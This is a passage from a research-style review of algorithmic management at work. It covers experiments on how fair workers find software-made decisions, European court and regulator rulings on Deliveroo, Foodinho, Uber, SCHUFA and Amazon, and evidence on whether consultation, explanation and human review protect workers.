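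In the largest study, which was closer to a real workplace, Newman and colleagues emailed the staff of a large American university about a possible new process for deciding on promotions, layoffs and pay. Staff knew at the time that changes to personnel policy were coming. Of the 1,654 who completed the survey, those who read about a process run by an algorithm rated it 3.35 on average, and those who read about one run by a personnel team rated it 3.52. The difference is so small that if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about the algorithm would give the lower rating only about 53 per cent of the time.

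The kind of information a process used affected staff ratings slightly more than whether software or people ran it. Staff rated processes based on numbers, such as hours worked and project completion rates, at 3.30, and processes based on qualities such as leadership at 3.58. This gap was about the same whether software or people made the decision.

Denise's pick rate is about as purely numerical a measure as an employer could use. By this logic, a human supervisor who judged her only on items per hour would also seem unfair. But all five studies were about decisions on individuals, so they can't show whether people object in the same way to a target for a whole building.

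Two of the other studies tested ways to make algorithmic decisions seem fairer. In one, 189 people read about a company setting its annual bonuses. Letting the personnel team adjust the algorithm's figures by up to 10 per cent made the process seem hardly any fairer than leaving it to the algorithm alone. A team that made its own decisions but could consult an algorithm seemed about as fair as a team without one. In the other, 213 students prepared for a recorded job interview that they believed an evaluator would score. More detail about the criteria made a human evaluator seem fairer, but it did not make an algorithm seem fairer.

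Newman and colleagues also tested something close to Thibaut and Walker's process control. They told 197 students about a performance review in which employees record a video to explain their results and put them in context. Students still rated the review less fair if an algorithm watched the video (3.87) than if a manager did (4.35). Some of the value of explaining oneself seems to depend on a person hearing the explanation.

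### Refused leave

In *What to expect from opening up 'black boxes'?*, Schlicker, Langer and colleagues (2021) asked 209 healthcare professionals to imagine that a person or an automated system had turned down their request for leave. Some got no explanation, while others got one based on treating everyone equally or on equity, which roughly means what each person deserves.

The professionals rated the human decision-maker as more respectful and more open to their views, which is close to Leventhal's criterion of representation. They rated the automated one as more consistent, which is his first criterion. Omitting an explanation lowered their ratings of the information they received only when a person, rather than software, had refused the request. Perhaps people expect reasons from a manager but not from a machine. If so, employers could explain less without lowering these ratings by having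 software refuse requests.

The second half of the study put the professionals in the manager's position and let them pass the decision to an automated system. Those who handed over an unpleasant decision often disclaimed responsibility for it. Denise's supervisor could similarly tell her that the system had moved her shift, leaving her with somebody to complain to but nobody who admitted making the decision.

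Treating workers equally may not be enough to make a rota fair. Uhde, Schlicker and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems*, interviewed healthcare workers and tested the findings in a survey with short scenarios. The workers agreed in principle that a fair schedule treats everyone equally, but in particular conflicts they wanted colleagues to work out whose need was greater. Software can share out weekend shifts evenly, but somebody has to tell it that one nurse has a funeral to attend and another would simply like the time off.

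*A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) combined 53 studies with 24,578 participants. People tended to rate algorithmic decisions lower than human ones for justice, fairness and trust, and algorithmic decisions made organisations less attractive to work for. These reactions depended on how people interacted with the algorithm and on whether it made the decision or assisted a person. The tasks the meta-analysis compares are job interviews, application screening and career development, so it provides little evidence on rotas or work pace, where the legal question is hardest.

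### A warehouse that preferred the algorithm

An experiment in one of Alibaba's warehouses in China gave the opposite result. Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, changed how pickers got their pick lists, which typically had about 20 items. Pickers had previously taken printed lists from a pile on a table. For 15 days, half of the workers got their lists from a person, while the other half scanned a barcode and got a list that seemed to come from an algorithm. The person handing out lists was secretly following the same algorithm.

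Workers who believed that an algorithm assigned their picking lists rated the process about one standard deviation fairer, so a typical worker in that group gave a higher rating than roughly five in six of the other workers. They also picked between 15.6 and 17.9 per cent more efficiently. The effects lasted beyond the first day, and a second experiment with different workers gave similar results. Americans who were asked online to imagine the same situation also thought the algorithm fairer.

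The result fits Leventhal's criteria well. A person who hands out lists could save the easy ones for friends, and workers may suspect this even when it isn't happening. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*, the largest productivity gains came from the workers most sensitive to fairness. Pick lists are also more or less interchangeable, so a manager who knew each picker could have done little to improve the assignments.

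Tasks that people have feelings about may be different. Lee cites a laboratory study by Lee and Baykal in which participants actually divided up tasks and thought an algorithm's division was less fair than a human one.

The warehouse experiment had only 50 workers. It also had no group that kept the old system of taking lists from a pile, so it can't show whether the algorithm made the process seem fairer than before or the new human distributor made it seem less fair. Workers who used to help themselves could easily suspect a supervisor of favouritism when he or she starts handing out the work.

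The workers were also on hourly pay, so they picked more for the same money. At a starting rate of 100 items an hour, they would pick between 125 and 143 more items in an eight-hour day. UCLA Anderson Review suggests that this kind of system can benefit both managers and workers. Managers clearly benefited, and workers felt more fairly treated, but they also worked faster, which is one of the likely causes of warehouse injuries. Fifteen days is too short to show whether the extra picking hurt anyone. If the firm later based its target on the higher output, the workers could lose the choice to slow down.

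The assignments themselves did not become fairer. Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*, from Bing Bai's university, attributes the gain to workers' belief in the algorithm. A supervisor might have had the same effect by choosing the lists and telling workers that a computer had chosen them.

### An algorithm that assigned legal cases

*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) describes a larger, more recent field experiment that found no such gain in output. It was run with Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where legal analysts prepare cases against companies accused of breaking environmental rules. Managers had always assigned the cases, and workloads were often uneven. In 2023 the agency tested an algorithm that distributed cases more evenly and accounted for how soon each would expire.

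Ferreira and Cermeño León compared 56 analysts who got their cases from the algorithm with 39 who got them from managers. Analysts in the managers' group finished about 40 per cent of their cases by the end of the year, and those in the algorithm's group finished about 5 percentage points less. Fines and appeals were much the same in both groups, so analysts in the managers' group weren't finishing more by working carelessly.

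Ferreira and Cermeño León favour the explanation that managers knew things the algorithm didn't, such as who wrote well and who was reliable near a deadline, and gave the difficult cases to experienced analysts. The estimate is imprecise. If the algorithm had made no difference, a gap this large would still have appeared by chance about 7 per cent of the time. Managers also supervised fewer analysts than usual, which may have let them choose more carefully.

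The experiment also tested a much lighter use of software, in which some cases came with a suggested completion date that analysts could ignore. The dates raised the share of cases finished on time by about 4 percentage points, mostly among cases that managers had assigned. The software seems to have helped most when it gave analysts information and a person chose the cases.

Ferreira and Cermeño León didn't measure whether the analysts thought the algorithm was fair. The analysts may well have thought so, because it gave them more equal workloads and left managers no way to favour a friend, though they finished less work under it.

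### Fairness ratings and harm

Lee's participants read about decisions but didn't have to live with them. They spent an average of 6.2 minutes on a survey and judged the treatment of an invented stranger, so none of them lost a day's pay or had to find a babysitter. Lee chose stories about strangers to discourage people from giving the answers they thought respectable. One late call to work may seem a minor annoyance on paper, but the Shift Project's surveys suggest that a year of them can affect sleep and family life. People might also get used to algorithms they dislike at first, and a single rating can't show either kind of change.

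Experiments that simulate a job are somewhat more realistic. Dong and colleagues built a workplace in the video game Minecraft and asked the workers about fairness after each evaluation. But the workers could still leave for good when the experiment ended.

A more serious problem is that people may think a harmful decision is fair. *For me or against me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) reports six experiments with 2,794 people on decisions that helped or hurt them. When a decision went against them, they thought it fairer if it came from AI than from a person, and reacted less negatively. In the first study by Newman and colleagues, participants thought an algorithm less fair for both layoffs and promotions, but they were judging how a company treated other people. People who are themselves turned down may suspect a human decision-maker of dislike or prejudice, and they have less reason to suspect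 a machine.

If so, the people an algorithm harms may be among the least likely to complain, much as workers in the experiment by Dong and colleagues accepted lower pay from an AI manager. The university's summary, HKUST (2026), warns that organisations may neglect to audit AI after launching it because they assume it is unemotional and follows rules.

Employers can also raise perceived fairness without fixing what workers object to, such as missing pay. In *When algorithmic managers fail to fulfill their promises* (2026), employees thought outcomes less fair when an algorithmic manager broke transactional promises, such as those about pay, than when it broke relational ones, such as those about support. The effect was strongest when the algorithm had no human-like traits, because it seemed more rigid. The paper suggests adding such traits to soften the reaction, but warns that this could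 blur accountability.

Critics raised the same concern about human managers long before algorithms managed workers. Robert MacCoun called procedural fairness a double-edged sword in 2005, because a respectful procedure can lead people to accept a bad outcome they would do better to fight. This is a reason not to use fairness ratings to decide which tools need oversight. The ratings still have value, because a worker who feels demeaned by a machine's judgement has been harmed, and the law often protects dignity for its own sake.

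People can also rate algorithmic evaluation too harshly, since they dislike it even though it helped some freelancers from poorer countries overcome discrimination.

### Thousands of small decisions

The theory of procedural justice grew out of trials, where there is one decision and an obvious time to speak. Dismissal fits this model well because a manager can call Denise in, hear about the bulky goods and the moved shifts, and change the decision.

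Work allocation has no such moment for objecting. With lists of 20 items, a picker working at 100 items an hour gets a new list every 12 minutes, or 40 in an eight-hour shift. If she spent three minutes objecting to each one, she would lose two hours a day and miss her target. She wouldn't want to, because no single list matters enough. Any harm comes from the length of the walks, the weight of the goods and the speed, added up over months. Denise's rota is in between, because a moved shift matters enough to complain about, but it would often be over before a manager had considered the complaint.

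To be useful, a hearing for workers has to cover the rule behind the decisions, such as the target, the points for declining a shift, or how late the rota may change. It would also have to come before the employer settles the rule. In the experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, students who spoke before the experimenter set their goal thought the procedure fairest, and only they had any chance of getting the goal changed.

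Eighty pickers can't all negotiate the same target separately, so someone would have to speak for them. In most of the experiments, one person faces one decision, so they don't show whether a worker feels heard when a colleague or union official speaks for her. If Lind and Tyler are right about respect, she might still want to speak for herself. But a representative could ask for a lower target for everyone who picks bulky goods, which Denise would find hard to get alone.

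## Court and regulator files

A union official needs to know how a target or points system works before she can ask for a different one, and employers seldom publish that. Courts and regulators can order them to disclose it. French inspectors obtained the exact thresholds at which Amazon's software logs a warehouse worker as idle, while the American workers Cheon and Erickson interviewed had to piece such details together online. Judges also have to decide whether what a particular tool does counts as a decision under the law, so their rulings apply the distinction between organising work and making decisions about people to real software.

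The files give a distorted picture of ordinary workplaces because schedules that work well don't lead to lawsuits. Most of the cases concern Amazon or delivery and ride-hailing platforms, which have organised opponents and are big enough to attract a regulator. A firm with 80 pickers and a points system will probably never appear in the files. The files also go out of date quickly. French inspectors visited Amazon in November 2019, and the final ruling came in December 2025. Most of the cases were about data protection, so nobody had to measure lost sleep, lost pay or injuries.

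### Deliveroo's booking score

Deliveroo's riders in Italy used to book their working sessions a week ahead. On Mondays the app opened the calendar to riders in three groups, at 11:00, 15:00 and 17:00, starting with those who had the best scores. According to IREL's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna*, the score combined reliability with participation, and riders with the lowest scores had little chance of booking anything. A rider's reliability score fell if she missed a booked session without cancelling at least 24 hours in advance, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italy*. Her participation score rose if she worked in the busiest hours.

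Three trade unions sued, and on 31 December 2020 the Bologna labour court ruled that the score was indirectly discriminatory, meaning that it applied the same rule to everyone but put a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. The software treated riders who overslept the same as those who were ill or on strike. All of them lost points and then had to choose from the remaining sessions. A striker could keep her score by cancelling a day ahead, but that would give the company a day to replace her.

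Deliveroo excused late absences in two situations, an injury at work and a failure of the platform. The judge concluded that the company was able to consider why someone was absent, and had chosen not to for sickness and strikes.

The court awarded €50,000 in damages and ordered Deliveroo to publicise the decision and change the algorithm, according to IOE's *Italy*. The order to change the algorithm had little practical effect, because Deliveroo had dropped the system nearly two months earlier. Lomas (2021) reported in *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking algorithm* that a Deliveroo spokesperson described the system as a "historic optional booking model".

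The rule for awarding points was enough for the unions' case, so they did not have to show that the software had made a decision about any particular rider. This makes equality law useful against tools that an employer presents as a way of filling shifts, whether or not the tools use AI.

Denise's reliability ranking works similarly, since she loses ten points for declining a moved shift whatever her reason. A union could argue that this disadvantages women, who more often look after children, but it would need evidence that women lost more points than men. The firm could reply that it needs people who turn up. The pick-rate target would be harder to challenge on these grounds unless, for example, older or disabled pickers struggled to meet it.

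### Foodinho's excellence score

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, has dealt with similar systems through fines. In June 2021 it fined Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo, €2.6 million. This was its first decision on delivery riders, according to Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021). A month later it fined Deliveroo €2.5 million, partly because the company had not been open enough about the algorithms that assigned orders and handled shift bookings, according to JD Supra.

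The Garante applied Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers automated individual decisions, to Foodinho's booking and assignment systems, though a company could easily describe such software as logistics. It did so because the systems together determined who could work and who got each order, with no person involved.

A second inquiry began after a rider died in a road accident in 2022 and Foodinho deactivated his account. In November 2024 the Garante fined the company €5 million over its handling of data on more than 35,000 riders and banned it from using facial recognition to check their identity. Foodinho had been sending riders' locations to third parties, sometimes while the riders were off duty, according to ID Tech's *Finding GDPR Violations, Italian Regulator Preemptively Prohibits Firm's Use of Facial Recognition*.

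By then the company was using an "excellence" score. According to QuotidianoPiù (2024), it combined four measures over 28 non-consecutive days and gave more weight to recent performance. If the system counted only days on which a rider worked, as this description suggests, a bad day would stay on the record for more than nine weeks for someone working three days a week, compared with under five weeks for someone working six. The extra weight on recent days would reduce this difference but not remove it.

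Enforcement Tracker's *Foodinho Srl* lists the GDPR articles the company breached, including those on the right to have a human step in and to contest an automated decision, and on the duty to assess risks in advance. Among other measures, the Garante told Foodinho to prevent discriminatory uses of ratings based on customer feedback, according to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024).

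In 2021 the authority told Foodinho to check that its booking and assignment algorithms did not discriminate. Three years later it had imposed a larger fine and was still dealing with the same kind of problem. One obstacle may be that Foodinho didn't control the software. The company told inspectors that its parent group developed and ran the algorithm that assigned deliveries. A rule that puts all its duties on the employer will often run into this obstacle, because few employers write their own software.

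### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

The most detailed rulings on which functions count as decisions come from the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. Drivers, most of them British, asked Uber and its competitor Ola for their personal data and an explanation of the software that managed them. Another group challenged Uber for closing their accounts over alleged fraud.

In March 2021 the Amsterdam district court rejected most of these claims. The central question was whether the software had legal or similarly significant effects on the drivers (EU Law Analysis, 2021). The court accepted this for Ola's automatic pay deductions but not for matching drivers with passengers. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a much broader view in three judgments, summarised in WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

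| Function | What it does | District court, 2021 | Court of Appeal, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching (Uber and Ola) | Offers each trip to a driver | Effect not significant enough | Automated decision |
| Fraud score (Ola) | Estimates how likely a driver is to be cheating | No automated decision shown | Automated decision |
| Earnings profile (Ola) | Classifies drivers by what they earn | No automated decision shown | Automated decision |
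| Deactivation (Uber) | Closes an account for alleged fraud | Staff had made the decision | Automated decision |

The appeal judges also counted Uber's fares and driver ratings, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands*.

The change on matching matters most for the distinction between process and person. The appeal judges considered that matching affects what drivers earn. A single match has little effect, because a driver who misses one trip usually gets another a few minutes later. But if a driver normally gets 20 trips a day at €12 each and the software starts offering her 10 per cent fewer, she loses €24 a day, or about €500 over a month of 21 working days. She could not trace that loss to any particular trip.

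Adding up small decisions in this way could bring much work allocation under Article 22 of the GDPR. It also fits poorly with the European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, which exclude task allocation by neutral criteria, such as distance from a delivery address, from the high-risk list. An app that matched people mainly by distance could be making automated decisions under the GDPR without counting as high-risk under the AI Act.

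The drivers won information, but the court did not stop Uber or Ola from using the software. It ordered Uber to explain how it used drivers' data in setting fares, and rejected trade secrecy as a reason for withholding what drivers needed to understand the decisions. In October 2023, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to obey the April ruling, plus €4,000 for each further day.

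In the deactivation case, Uber argued that its risk staff had reviewed the drivers' files. The drivers had received messages saying the decision was final, and most of the messages did not specify what the driver had done, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Nobody had spoken to the drivers in person, according to WageIndicator. Uber also gave the court too little evidence of what its reviewers knew and how they reached their conclusions. The judges decided the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

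### When a score is the decision

Eight months later the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about a credit score. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it gave her only general information, saying that its method was a trade secret and that the banks made the decisions. An administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the Court of Justice. DFN (2023), a legal newsletter from Germany's research network, discusses the Wiesbaden court's doubts.

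On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice held that the score itself was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Its reasoning went as follows:

- The word "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability.
- SCHUFA produced the score by profiling, with nobody involved.
- According to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case, so the score significantly affected the applicant.
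- If only the bank's refusal counted, the applicant would fall into a gap. The bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, while SCHUFA could explain it but would have no duty to.

The ruling applies quite well to the flag that recommends dismissing Denise. Her warehouse gets two or three dismissal recommendations every four weeks, or about 30 a year. The score looks decisive if managers dismiss 29 of those 30 people, but looks like one piece of information among several if they dismiss 14.

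The count alone can't show whether the score determines who is dismissed, because a careful manager might agree with 29 good recommendations. Comparing people near the 60-point threshold would help. If the firm dismisses nearly everyone on 55 and keeps nearly everyone on 60, and their records otherwise look much the same, the score is determining the outcome. An inspector could check this from the firm's files, but Denise couldn't, because she sees only her own.

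Denise's case might be weaker than the one in SCHUFA because her employer controls both the score and the dismissal. Since these aren't divided between two companies, the employer could argue that the ruling is about agencies that sell scores to others. But the judges also wanted to prevent companies from getting round Article 22 by calling the automated part mere preparation, and a single employer can do that too. The division between companies returns if the employer buys the scoring from a vendor that keeps its method secret.

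Denise doesn't need SCHUFA to challenge the ranking that allocates extra shifts. The open question is whether losing 12.5 per cent of her usual pay was significant enough. The Amsterdam court's approach to matching would help her.

Productivity scores are harder to classify because the same score can have several uses. Suppose a warehouse calculates each picker's average items per hour. If supervisors use the average only to offer training, it probably has no significant effect on anyone. If the firm starts giving extra shifts to the top 30 pickers, that could count as an automated decision, even though the software hasn't changed and the vendor might not know about the new use.

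Even a complete win under SCHUFA would leave the target of 100 items an hour in place, because the target isn't a score. Denise could ask how the firm calculated her 55 points, and the answer would correctly show that she had missed the target twice. The Court of Justice strengthened this right to an explanation in February 2025, when it held in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria that handing over a formula is not enough.

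### Amazon's scanners in Hanover

Courts have been more favourable to employers on monitoring. The data-protection commissioner of Lower Saxony ordered Amazon to stop continuously collecting up-to-the-minute performance data on workers at its warehouse in Winsen, near Hamburg. Amazon challenged the order in the administrative court in Hanover and won on 9 February 2023.

The court had to balance workers' personal rights against Amazon's business interests (Palenberg, Müller and colleagues, 2023, *Wie schnell arbeiten meine Mitarbeitenden?*). It accepted that Amazon needed current figures to move people between tasks as orders rose and fell, and that the data helped managers identify training needs, give feedback and make personnel decisions. The monitoring was a real intrusion, but Amazon did it openly and recorded people's output, not their private conversations or conduct. The judges thought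 objective figures could make feedback and promotion fairer than relying on a supervisor's impressions would.

That last argument has some support. Pickers at Alibaba thought work assignments were fairer when they believed an algorithm had made them. But a figure free of favouritism can still leave out what matters, as Denise's average of 91 items an hour did.

Commissioner Barbara Thiel maintained that workers' rights outweighed Amazon's interests (LfD Niedersachsen, *Urteil zur Beschäftigtendatenerhebung bei Amazon Winsen*, 2023), and her office appealed (Correctiv, *Nach Urteil zur Mitarbeiterkontrolle bei Amazon*). Soon afterwards, in March 2023, the EU's Court of Justice cast doubt on the type of German provision that employers use to justify processing staff data. DFN said this left German employee data protection on the brink. German judges may now have to weigh the same interests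 directly under the GDPR.

### Amazon's scanners in France

France's regulator, the CNIL, went further than the German commissioner and lost on the same kind of point. On 27 December 2023 it fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) describes three unlawful indicators that the company calculated from workers' handheld scanners:

- "Stow Machine Gun" flagged an error if someone storing goods scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one.
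- "Idle time" recorded any gap of ten minutes or more.
- "Latency under ten minutes" recorded gaps of between one and ten minutes.

The CNIL considered it excessive to measure interruptions so precisely that workers might have to justify every one. It also objected to Amazon keeping every worker's indicators for 31 days. It argued that supervisors could use live data to see who needed help, and that weekly totals would be enough for planning work and assessing people.

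On 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, found all three indicators lawful. According to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring*, the judges found that the 1.25-second rule was a way to catch storage mistakes and did not set workers' pace. They accepted the idle-time indicator because it ignored gaps of up to ten minutes and did not govern legal breaks. They found that the latency indicator covered only the periods just before and after breaks, a much narrower reading than the CNIL's.

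The court upheld the complaint about storing data for 31 days and cut the fine to €15 million. Amazon had not disputed some smaller breaches, such as failing to inform temporary workers properly and weak security for its video system.

According to ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), the Conseil d'État found that the indicators did not excessively infringe workers' rights to privacy or to healthy and safe working conditions. But the case was about the indicators, not the speed Amazon expects. The CNIL had itself accepted that Amazon's high performance targets could justify using the scanners.

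This leaves out much of the pressure on workers. A picker who is away for nine and a half minutes does not appear in the idle-time indicator, but the absence lowers her hourly rate. Even if a French court banned every idle-time measure, her hourly rate would still give her a reason to hurry back.

The ruling on storage has a similar weakness. If Denise's firm deleted her individual scans and kept only weekly averages, it would still have the 91 and the 94, which are enough for it to take away 20 points. Shorter storage protects her from a manager who searches through a month of her movements, but not from the target.

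### Uber's fine for automatic deactivation

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers. The penalty is by far the largest to date and concerns drivers who lost their work. The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, filed a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

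The Dutch privacy regulator found that Uber's software tracked drivers' conduct and customers' feedback. Vimal's *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m* (2026) reports that the software automatically suspended accounts over suspected fraud and permanently closed those whose ratings stayed low. Uber also failed to inform drivers properly, according to Dutch News' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026).

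Uber strongly disagrees with the Dutch regulator's fine and plans to appeal. It says its policies include human reviews (Sterling, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The company made a similar argument to the Amsterdam appeal judges in 2023 and lost, but the new case covers a different set of deactivations, and the evidence may be stronger or weaker. Large privacy fines often change after they are announced, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. A court in Rome annulled a €15 million penalty against OpenAI in 2026, and Amazon's French fine fell by more than half.

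Uber's penalty is 55 times what Amazon finally had to pay in France. Company size doesn't explain the difference, because maximum GDPR fines rise with worldwide turnover and Amazon is the larger company. The Dutch authority leads on Uber for the whole EU, while the French case covered one country. The main remaining breach in the French case concerned data storage, whereas Uber's drivers lost access to their income.

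The amounts of the fines are not a reliable measure of harm, because regulators can only fine what the law prohibits. The GDPR has no article on work pace, so an employer can set a target that injures many workers without being fined under it. The amounts therefore don't justify concentrating oversight on dismissals.

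## Whether consultation, explanation and human review help

A rule that covers the right software helps workers only if the duties it imposes have an effect. Researchers have studied consultation, explanation and human review much less than the software itself. Most of the evidence comes from surveys of workplaces where employers already consult or explain, or from experiments unrelated to employment.

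### Consultation before the design is fixed

The closest thing to a trial of consultation is a laboratory experiment for the OECD in three German manufacturing firms. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) describes how workers took part in a simulation of an algorithmic management system. Changing the simulation affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives consulted each other and agreed on a design that they judged would keep the firm's productivity gains and improve the jobs.

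In Denise's warehouse, one design could do both. Suppose a tenth of the 38,400 items picked each day are bulky, and the pickers persuade the firm to lower the target for those items from 100 an hour to 90. The rota would need about four hours of work a day on top of the current 384. Denise averaged 91 and 94 bulky items an hour in the two weeks, so she would have met the lower target both times and kept her 20 points. The pickers know that bulky goods take longer, which the people who set the target may not know.

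A simulation can't show whether managers would keep to the agreed design in the busiest week of the year, or whether workers would tire over several months. The productivity result is also a judgement by the participants, so it is weaker than Aloisi and De Stefano's summary that consultation "preserved productivity gains". Milanez calls for further research with more participants, sectors and countries.

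Krzywdzinski (2024) points out in *Between control and participation* that German law gives workers favourable conditions for making themselves heard. A German works council can block some monitoring systems until the employer reaches an agreement with it. The choice of country therefore matters, because managers who could ignore the workers' suggestions might have settled on a different design.

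The FEPS survey of Nordic union members, which covers many more real workplaces, linked algorithmic management to less autonomy, more stress, and lower trust and job satisfaction. The links with autonomy, trust and satisfaction disappeared where workers had significant influence on company decisions and employers involved them in introducing new computer systems. These links were also weaker where managers explained their decisions clearly. But workload, stress and insecurity rose with algorithmic management no matter how much influence workers had or how open managers were.

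Giving workers influence seems to change how they feel about being managed by software more than how hard they work under it. One possible reason is that employers consult workers about the system but not about the target. For example, a committee may discuss which data the scanners will collect but not whether 100 items an hour is too many.

The survey can't show that influence was the cause, since an employer who listens to staff is probably better in other ways too. But if that were the whole explanation, their staff should also have been less stressed by the software, and they weren't. The survey of German blue-collar workers also found no sign that consultation protected workers against stress. Hilde Nagell's Norwegian report in the same FEPS series, however, found far fewer negative effects where management was open about its decisions, and in some cases none.

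Consultation of this quality may be uncommon. According to TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, 63 per cent of firms in the OECD's employer survey said they consulted workers, but they mainly consulted managers. TUAC represents trade unions at the OECD, so it has an interest in this point. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) found many cases in British call centres in which employers consulted workers' representatives only after deciding to adopt AI. By then the representatives had little chance to influence its effects on pay or discipline.

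### Negotiated limits on monitoring

Unions have bargained over call-centre monitoring since at least the 1980s, so call centres are a good place to see what workers ask for when they have some power. O'Brady and Doellgast (2021), in *Collective Voice and Worker Well-being*, surveyed 1,894 union-represented American call-centre workers at six telecommunications employers. They asked how helpful the union had been over monitoring, training, discipline and predictable schedules, and how often workers felt burned out.

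Workers who rated their union one standard deviation more helpful were about a fifth of a standard deviation less exhausted. Workers' views of monitoring accounted for a little over two-fifths of this association. Those with helpful unions were more likely to say that the company's metrics were reasonable and that it used the data to develop their skills, and workers who said so were less exhausted.

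The effect is modest, and only 5.4 per cent of eligible workers replied to the survey. Exhaustion might also make people think less of their union. Even with a union, workers gave an average of only 1.96 out of 5 when asked whether monitoring helped them develop.

The contracts are more informative than the averages. One allowed managers to use no more than eight monitored calls a month for anything that might lead to discipline. Another capped observations at 30 a year. A third let agents choose between remote monitoring and a supervisor sitting beside them, and promised feedback by the end of the day. It also ruled out discipline based on monitoring, except in serious matters such as fraud or when coaching hadn't worked.

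A cap on the number of calls a manager may review makes the manager less likely to find a punishable slip. If an agent makes such a slip on 2 per cent of calls, a manager who listens to eight calls has about a 15 per cent chance of hearing one. The chance rises to 40 per cent with 25 calls, roughly the number that managers at that employer might go through if they were targeting somebody. Software that transcribes all of the agent's 630 calls in a month would find about 13 slips, and it would find slips by nearly every other agent too.

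In an interview with Isaacs (2026), *Angry callers, complex calls*, O'Brady describes how managers who want to get rid of a worker, perhaps because she complained or took a lot of leave, can use AI transcripts to catch every error she makes. Arbitrators then look at the evidence and often don't see that the company has singled her out. Because the errors in her file are real, a limit on what the employer may collect or use protects her better than a hearing at the end.

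Contract clauses need active enforcement. Union officials told O'Brady and Doellgast that employers took advantage of words such as "could" and "may", and that stewards had to keep filing grievances. One union gave out mock awards to bad managers and publicised them in its newsletter.

European unions can rely more on the law. Virginia Doellgast, Ines Wagner and Sean O'Brady compared contact centres at a German and a Norwegian telecommunications company in *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services*. In both, worker representatives protected privacy and some discretion over the work, through different combinations of legal rights to a joint say, enforcement of data-protection law, and established cooperation with management. "Legal rights are crucial", Doellgast told Greco (2023), though countries can provide them in different ways.

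O'Brady also describes German and Italian cases where employers are allowed to monitor teams but not individuals, and says that managers often agree with the arrangement. Team figures make it hard to build a file on one person. But they don't lower a team's target, and colleagues may start pressuring whoever is slowest.

### Explanation and control

Notice and explanation are the easiest duties to impose. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) reports a survey of 1,634 American union members, 38 per cent of whom knew of at least one clause in their contract about monitoring or automated management. Clauses requiring notice were the most common, at 23 per cent. Only 12 per cent had a right to correct the data, and 42 per cent didn't know what their contract said on the subject.

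Members whose contracts had such clauses were more likely to say that they understood the tools and had a say in how the employer used technology. Hertel-Fernandez doesn't claim that the clauses caused this. Active members probably know their contracts better and speak up more anyway.

About half of members said they understood how tracking affected their job, but only 38 per cent said they had meaningful input. About a quarter understood the tools but had no influence over them. Similarly, if Denise's employer explained the points system perfectly, she could predict which week she would lose her extra shift, but she would still have no influence over the system.

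In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tested explanation and control separately. Groups had to share out goods, and an algorithm proposed a division. The researchers explained the algorithm's standard of fairness, then showed people how their own stated preferences had led to the result, and finally let the group change the division together.

Explaining the standard did not make the algorithm seem fairer. Showing people how it had reached the result had mixed effects, and some thought it less fair once they saw what others had received. Letting the group change the division raised perceived fairness throughout. People could correct a division that didn't suit them, and they also learned that no division would please everyone.

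A shift-swapping app, like the one at Gap, gives workers this kind of control over a rota. They can trade a Saturday for a colleague's Thursday without having to persuade a manager. This works because the shifts already exist and only need to be redistributed. Swapping can't fix a pick rate that is too high for every picker or a labour budget that is too small for the shop.

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its answers, and that it made little difference whether they could adjust them a lot or only slightly. An employer who wanted to keep workers content might therefore give them only token control. In Newman and colleagues' bonus experiment, by contrast, giving the personnel team a 10 per cent margin for adjustment hardly helped, but the workers themselves had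 no control.

### Human reviewers

Legislators choose human review more often than any other safeguard. The evidence on it is mixed, but some from British call centres is encouraging. Call centres there now use AI to score the sentiment of calls, and union representatives told Pannini and Benassi that these scores could change the variable part of pay by up to 40 per cent. In some centres, agents can ask a manager to review a badly scored call. Workers felt less negative about the software where they could challenge scores easily and managers could correct mistakes.

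That evidence is about feelings and doesn't show how many scores the managers corrected. Pannini and Benassi also report that many managers had only a limited understanding of the algorithms behind the evaluations. According to TUAC, 27 per cent of managers in the OECD's survey found their tools' logic hard to follow.

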